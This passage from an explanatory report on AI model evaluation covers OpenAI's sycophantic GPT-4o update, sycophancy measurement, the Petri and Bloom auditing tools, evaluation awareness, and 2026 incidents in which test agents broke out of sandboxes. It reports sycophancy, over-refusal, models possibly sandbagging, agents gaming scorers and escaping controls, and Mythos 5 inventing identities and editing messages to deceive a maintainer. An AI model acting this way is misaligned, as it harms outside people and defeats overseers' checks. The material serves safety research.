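At $w=0.1$ the honest reply scores higher than the flattering one, 0.59 to 0.52. Above $w=1/3$ the flattering reply scores higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. At $w=0.4$, for example, the flattering reply leads by 0.58 to 0.56. If two changes each added 0.15 to a starting weight of 0.1, both would look harmless when tested alone, because each would raise the weight only to 0.25, but together they would raise it to 0.4.

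### What the checks found

OpenAI described four kinds of check that its updates went through before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
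| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions | How the model came across to experienced model designers | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and those given it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

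OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products. It had expected this update to be "fairly subtle", and it mentions no red team in either of its accounts of the update. Red-teamers playing hostile users might well have missed the problem anyway, because the people at risk could trigger it just by asking for an opinion.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. The company had tests for false statements and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch.

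The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was left out of the formal test results. The difference matters because a company has a better excuse for overruling testers who are vaguely uneasy than testers who have identified a specific problem.

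Managers then relied on the figures rather than the testers' doubts, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI informally calls the hands-on sessions "vibe checks". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, took the name as more evidence that the whole AI industry relies on vibes. In this case, OpenAI would have done better to trust the testers' impressions.

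### Why more users would not have helped

The A/B test had a big advantage over most of the red-teaming described so far, because its inputs came from real people using the product. Those people must have received plenty of flattering replies, but the test recorded whether users liked a reply, so a flattering reply that pleased someone counted in the update's favour.

A bigger test would have made this worse, because the case for release would have looked more precise while OpenAI still knew nothing about sycophancy. If 55% of 1,000 side-by-side comparisons favour the new version, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons it is 0.3 points, which is ten times as precise.

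The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both used thumbs ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that uses the same ratings then shows the change as an improvement. Anthropic introduced a similar weakness in its 2022 study when it graded models with the score it had trained them to maximise.

The A/B test may still have measured what users wanted accurately. The loudest complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the majority may have preferred the new version, at least for a few days. People often enjoy flattery, so counting satisfied users is a bad way to detect it.

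The expert testers had far fewer conversations, but a common fault shows up quickly even in a small test. They could also notice problems that weren't on any list, because they weren't scoring a fixed set of harms.

OpenAI's lists were also out of date. The company said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. STAR's comparison with real complaints had pointed to the same gap in 2024.

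### What an impression is worth

Still, "slightly off" is very little to go on. It doesn't indicate how often the model failed or how seriously, and it could also describe a harmless habit such as overusing exclamation marks. The warning is also famous because it turned out to be right, so judging the testers fairly would require knowing how often they had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble.

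Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that the testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update they object to is faulty is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.3}\approx12\%$$

A 12% chance of a serious fault in a product with 500 million weekly users is easily enough to justify another week of tests, although a company that scrapped every such update would lose seven good ones for each bad one. OpenAI presented its decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. It could also have asked the testers for their worst examples, used those to define the problem, and counted how often the problem occurred in the old and new versions.

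Counting sycophantic replies would have taken little effort. One common test gives a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and checks whether the praise changes. By the formula used for the hiring audits, about 700 replies from each version of the model would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 15%. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions another, syco-bench, which one developer, Tim Duffy, had built by the time the article appeared.

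Once someone has defined the harm, large tests become useful again. They can measure how often it occurs, compare versions of the model and show which kinds of conversation are worst. A handful of testers cannot do any of this reliably.

It's less certain that such a test would have stopped the release. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had one, but asks what it would have shown. The March version was already too flattering, so a test that only looked for a rise since March could have made a bad update look like a small change. The test would also have needed the power to block a launch. OpenAI's tests for deception mostly didn't have it, and there is no obvious reason why managers would have treated a sycophancy score differently when the A/B results were so good.

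### What OpenAI changed

The most important change OpenAI announced in May 2025 was that it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it before release. Volunteers who want to give feedback aren't typical users, but they may well be better at noticing problems that nobody has defined in advance.

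OpenAI published its first detailed results on sycophancy in August, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It gave the models conversations resembling real use and scored their replies for sycophancy (lower is better). The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In a random sample of replies to real users from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

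The second result is more convincing because it comes from actual conversations rather than a fixed test set. But both results are relative reductions, and without the starting rates they don't show how often GPT-5 flattered people. The reductions may also have been measured against a model other than the withdrawn update.

OpenAI also used the sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model could have learned either to flatter people less or to flatter them in ways the grader doesn't catch. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short run but warns that flattery becomes more dangerous when users can't detect it. Fresh hands-on testing would be a sensible check, since people who talk to the model at length may notice flattery that falls outside the grader's definition.

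The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" with small touches such as "Good question". In the announcement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It had no such test in April. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

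### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

Developers now test for sycophancy with fixed sets of prompts, simulated conversations and samples of real use. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI also ran such tests on each other's models.

One of the largest published measurements comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used software to find 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, given only deserved praise and spoken frankly.

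It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it. Relationships made up about 12% of the conversations but, by these figures, roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when the user pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%.

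A few testers could have noticed that Claude sided too readily with people complaining about their partners. But they could hardly have found that the problem was nearly three times as common in those conversations as in all conversations where people sought guidance, or known that it should be worked on first.

With so many conversations, the sampling error on the 9% is only about 0.3 points. The grader's errors are probably much larger, and Anthropic checked only a small subset by hand, drawn from conversations users had agreed to share. A Claude model that is too agreeable may also grade agreeableness too leniently.

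Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. To test the result, it took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. The test also somewhat favours the newer model, because it used conversations in which earlier models had failed, and the newer model may fail in different ones.

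OpenAI builds many of its safety tests in a similar way, from conversations that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these deliberately hard cases don't represent average use. It also describes alignment evaluations that can now block a model even from wider use inside the company, a much stricter rule than the one under which OpenAI released the April update.

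## Auditing frontier models with AI agents

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what its developer intends when it could do something else, such as deceive a user or sabotage work. A list of questions is a poor test because such behaviour tends to appear while a model is working through a task with files, e-mail and other tools. A tester therefore has to simulate an office, fill it with documents, run the model for many turns, and read a transcript that may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

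Anthropic gives most of this work to other AI models. An agent called the *auditor* fills in the details of a situation and talks to the target model, playing both the user and the tools. A judge then scores the transcript. SIM-VAIL tested mental-health chatbots in much the same way. Anthropic introduced its auditing agent in the 2025 system card for Claude 4 (the report a developer publishes with a new model). That October, Anthropic released *Petri* (2025), a version anyone can use.

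### Petri, from seed to score

An audit with Petri starts from a *seed instruction*, a paragraph in which a researcher describes the situation as they would to a colleague. One seed tells the auditor to play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through their drip. The patient should sound possibly paranoid but say nothing clearly implausible. Specific seeds work best. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at writing variations on one that a person supplies.

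The auditor writes the target's system prompt and the user's messages. If the target opens a file or searches the web, the auditor makes up the result. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another message, or write the opening words of the target's reply. Early versions of the auditor either gave up after one refusal or pressured the target into behaviour that would have been interesting only if it had come unprompted. Anthropic says the balance is better now but still imperfect.

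The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user, self-preservation and a catch-all called "misaligned behavior". It must pick out quotations before writing a summary, which reduced made-up details. Adding some vaguer dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", also seemed to help. Without them, judges sometimes ignored their instructions and marked a transcript as misaligned when something in it was only worth a second look. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

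For the first trial, Anthropic wrote 111 seeds and ran them on 14 models. Five models each audited every target with every seed, and all five judged each conversation, so each target had 555 conversations and 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning, mostly in extreme scenarios.

The 2,775 scores are weaker evidence than 2,775 independent scores would be, because five auditors worked from each seed and five judges read each conversation. The number of seeds, 111, is the better measure of coverage. Anthropic also warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since many of the seeds aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored.

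In the trial, some models working as agents inside an invented organisation tried to report its wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, listed four possible causes, and varied them one at a time. Models reported more often when they were acting autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved. But they sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as safe. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models playing a role in what looked like a story. If so, an audit that relies on dramatic scenarios partly measures how a model continues a story.

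### Bloom: counting one behaviour

Petri is for finding problems. To measure how often a known problem occurs, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a second tool. The researcher describes a single behaviour, such as "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Bloom then works through four stages:

1. An agent reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about.
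2. It invents scenarios, for instance a user who believes they communicate telepathically with their pet.
3. It plays the user and any tools in each scenario until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its turn limit.
4. A judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate. It is a kind of attack success rate, since the agent tries to elicit the behaviour and stops once it succeeds.

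An evaluation with Bloom measured four behaviours in 16 models and took a few days. It used three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. With 300 conversations, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, if the scenarios are different enough to count as independent. Bloom's diversity setting controls how many scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios, each in five versions.

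One of the four behaviours was a model's tendency to favour itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally. Bloom ranked four Claude models for this bias in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test had, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased under nearly every setting the researchers tried, but the order of the other three was less stable. The researchers measured the ranking's stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking never changes and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the testing model did.

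To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Both figures are good, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each, so they are weak evidence of how well the judge scores any single behaviour.

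Automated judges also make the errors that the red-teaming studies found, and some may favour models from their own developer. In the Petri trial, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other developers' models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. Bowman and colleagues used a forerunner of Petri with 250 seeds to compare four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Both companies turned off some of their models' usual filters for these tests.

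No model was "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with plainly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected. When the system prompt encouraged this, a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring high for over-refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

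All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. In the worst cases, a model first questioned a simulated user's delusions and suggested getting help, but when the user ignored the suggestion, it began encouraging the delusions within a few turns.

In its own half of the exercise, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. As a result, they made fewer false statements than o3 and o4-mini, but their accuracy was still low when they did answer. These refusals make the score hard to interpret. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 40 wrong. The first makes fewer errors, but it is wrong half the time when it answers, compared with 42% for the second, and it gives 15 correct answers instead of 55.

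The exchange also exposed weaknesses in the tests. The Claude models looked worse than o3 on one set of jailbreaks, but about the same once OpenAI corrected for the automated grader's errors. The Claude models did well at obeying a system prompt when a user contradicted it, but human red-teamers had developed the test prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the test may have missed different weaknesses in Claude.

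### Why refusals and single prompts mislead

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) addresses both problems. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Such an evaluation should test whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input, and refusing is often wrong.

A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic regards declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself. In biology and computer security, it wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the details that would make an attack practical. Developers therefore need to count both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how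 often it refuses harmless ones.

Some public tests already do this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index on 1 December that combines five evaluations and rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index would still be a poor guide to the suicide example, where the quality of the reply matters more than whether the model gave one.

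Single-prompt tests are misleading because people often get harmful help from a model gradually, over several messages. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as a way to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they show that the user means to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to the last reply, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

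That rule is sensible, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, the same model fails 10% of conversations with five replies and 33% of those with twenty. Longer conversations don't always bring out more of a fault, though. In Bloom's test of self-favouring, the rate tended to fall after the first turn because the model could take back its biased answer.

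Testing a model only with single prompts can miss large differences in how it handles longer conversations. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, gave harmless replies to 99.14% of a set of difficult single prompts, according to *Section 8*, part of a set of reader's notes on the model's system card. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had similar results. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, however, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6.

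Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-prompt test and at least 100 for a complex test that uses whole conversations. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 conversations with no failures. The same guidance lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common fault. Bloom's benchmarks and Anthropic's half of the 2025 exchange both have this fault, because a Claude model graded Claude models in each.

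### From test results to changes in the product

System cards now report many kinds of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agent safety and a broad alignment assessment. Outside its system cards, Anthropic has used Petri to search simulated workplaces for failures that could plausibly do harm.

Siren, a test that Anthropic published on 24 November 2026, shows what a developer can do with the results. It gives a model routine work in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to limit what the model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes and left something useful for the task outside them. The question was whether the model would go and get it. (A second sandbox, with no outside connection, surrounded the first.)

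ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes tests of recent Claude models in more than 1,700 scenarios across 26 environments. The models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Much of the behaviour may have come from unclear boundaries, which companies using the models can fix with better instructions.

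Misuse, which was counted separately, varied widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. One of the researchers thought the newer models' extra training on staying within the rules could be a main reason for the improvement. Anthropic also used Siren to adjust the part of Claude Code, its programming agent, that checks commands before they run.

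Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that these rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. The models ran without the protections of the released products, and every scenario contained a temptation. If the extra training resembled Siren's scenarios, part of the drop could be due to familiarity with this kind of test. Testing in new environments would help settle that more than running another thousand scenarios in the same 26 environments.

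### Planting a fault to test the auditors

Nobody knows how many faults a new model has, so an audit's results can't show how many it missed. Researchers can test an audit with an *auditing game*, in which they give a model a known fault and check whether the audit finds it.

Gupta and colleagues made ten altered versions of Claude, each with a system prompt that gave it an odd habit, such as flattering users or growing steadily more excitable. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered version and 50 with the ordinary model, and the researchers did this three times. The judge couldn't see the system prompt. For nine of the ten habits, the altered version scored clearly higher than the ordinary model.

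The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one, though nobody had planted the habit, so there was no difference to detect. This was a failure of the game more than of the auditor.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that played the user. With most models in that role, the version of the tested model whose system prompt told it to grow more excitable scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary version on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5 in the role, the difference was about 1 point, so a developer who had used GPT-5 as the tester could easily have missed the fault.

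The nine-out-of-ten result also comes from a small sample. If the ten habits were a random draw from all possible faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. They weren't a random draw, and the test was easy in two ways. Bloom had a description of each habit before it started, whereas someone auditing a new model doesn't know what to look for. The altered models also weren't told to hide anything.

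### When the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests showed that models can identify a fairness test when asked. This evaluation awareness is a bigger problem in an alignment audit, which is meant to reveal what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can distort results. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, since a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. In a test of its behaviour, it might act more honestly and cooperatively than in ordinary use.

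Simulated situations contain many clues that they are simulated. Anthropic found Petri transcripts with messages dated 2024, which a model trained on later text could recognise as out of date. The auditor also didn't write like a human user. Its messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real chat messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $f_1$ its failure rate in those, and $f_0$ its failure rate in the rest. The audit then measures

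$$a f_1+(1-a)f_0$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, a true failure rate of 1% appears as 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind only makes the 0.1% estimate more precise.

Researchers can't observe $a$ directly. They usually count how often a model mentions in its reasoning or replies that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. The count can also change for reasons other than a change in $a$. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same notes on the Mythos Preview card, such remarks were about 30% more common with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and different wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

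Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company also considers it possible that a model could deliberately underperform, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice.

The main remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against it, along with 70 new scenarios. Kumari reports that Anthropic now also builds scenarios from real transcripts of its models' internal use and runs them on realistic infrastructure. The documents and requests then come from people instead of an AI auditor that overuses the word "curious". But transcripts from inside an AI company cover only part of what outside users do, and they only record situations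 that have already come up. An auditor still has to invent the rare, high-stakes situations, which are the hardest to make believable.

### What a clean audit is worth

In July 2026, Alexa Pan argued in a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that developers' system cards and risk reports overstate how reliable alignment assessments are. She thought the tests for hidden abilities looked weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do, and a model could plausibly underperform on purpose.

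The crux is the detection rate, meaning the chance that an audit would find a serious fault if the model had one. Suppose that a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of such a fault, and that a sound model always passes. If the detection rate is $d$, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

| Detection rate | Chance of a serious fault after a clean audit |
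|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the developer learns almost nothing from the audit. At 99%, the audit nearly settles whether the model has the fault. If a system card reports thousands of simulated conversations but no detection rate, a reader can't tell which of these rows applies. Tests with planted habits, like Bloom's, suggest a high detection rate for faults that a model displays openly, but they offer little reassurance about hidden ones.

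There is some direct evidence that alignment assessments miss misaligned behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement, stated in a first review, was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The assessment had failed to catch some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. METR also recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

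Developers reply that they don't rely on the audit alone. In the August risk report, Anthropic argues that a severe and pervasive hidden fault is very unlikely, based on the alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an examination of how it trained the current models. It argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it were wrong. Even so, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

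Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than any one of them, but auditing a model and drawing on experience with earlier models are not fully independent. That experience presumably includes audits of the earlier models, so a blind spot shared by all the audits would weaken both arguments. Monitoring a model during real work is more independent because it doesn't require anyone to build a convincing imitation of that work. Anthropic says it will keep investing in monitoring for this reason. Monitoring can also miss things, however, and Anthropic concedes in its report that models may understand how they are monitored better than its researchers believe.

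## Unattended tests that reached live systems in 2026

DeepMind could let Gopher answer half a million questions unsupervised because bad replies were only saved to a file. An agent can also run programs, open accounts and send requests over a network. If its test environment isn't fully isolated, a mistake can hurt people outside the test, and nobody may be there to stop it.

Doing more runs makes rare faults easier to find, but it also makes this harm more likely. If one run in 20,000 goes badly wrong, a developer who does 100,000 runs can expect about five such failures. These are useful discoveries in a chat test, but each may be a break-in if the test can reach live systems.

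In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies. All three were measuring how well models can hack. They had switched off some of the protections that released products have, because testers can't tell whether a model could do a task it refuses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
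| Size of the test | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs, reviewed afterwards | 122 runs |
| Out of bounds | About 700 agents in the attack | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents got round the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Supervision during the runs | General security alerts | No effective live monitoring | General security alerts |
| Time until the tester found out | Nine days from the start of the break-in | About three months for the earliest case | About three days |

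### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden code, the "flag", as proof. The agents had no direct internet access and weren't supposed to be able to contact each other. But they shared an internal server for installing software, and found ways to leave notes on it and reach the internet through it.

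Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, one of them on contract from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

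Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

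OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared server had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

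OpenAI's agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

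The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private file from one user's account and misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, but had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company had trouble getting help from commercial AI models, whose guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open Chinese model to piece together about 17,600 logged events. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

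### Real companies in a fictional exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs, about one in every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a researcher who watched 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing an incident.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's systems to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

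In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

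Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without the review. Irregular's environment had also given OpenAI's models internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name.

### Ten runs at AISI

AISI used seven models to compare two simulated networks as tests of hacking ability. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

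In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone objected in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

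The agents' behaviour began on 25 July. Nothing had been designed to monitor the evaluation itself, so no one looked until 28 July, when a general security system detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

### The model or the set-up?

One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask whether a conscientious person with the same instructions and information would have done the same.

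A person told that there was no internet might well have attacked the real website in Irregular's exercise at first. Anthropic therefore calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number so it could open an e-mail account and publish its package. Anthropic admits that a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

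AISI's set-up had faults. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds, and no instruction forbade deceiving outsiders. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed, and most people wouldn't need to be told not to invent false identities to trick a stranger.

OpenAI's set-up had unsolvable tasks, a shared server and staff who let the run continue after an alert. The agents also failed. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. This was partly a result of training. OpenAI found cases in which it had rewarded the model for getting round restrictions, and probing for ways round them became more common during one training run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product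 cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. The set-up can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour, but a better set-up doesn't make a badly behaved model safe to leave unattended.

### What a chat could not show

Asking a model whether it would stop if it discovered that a target was real tests only how it answers, but the three Claude models actually faced that situation. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but concluded that it wasn't, and the newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees a hint of improvement but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it.

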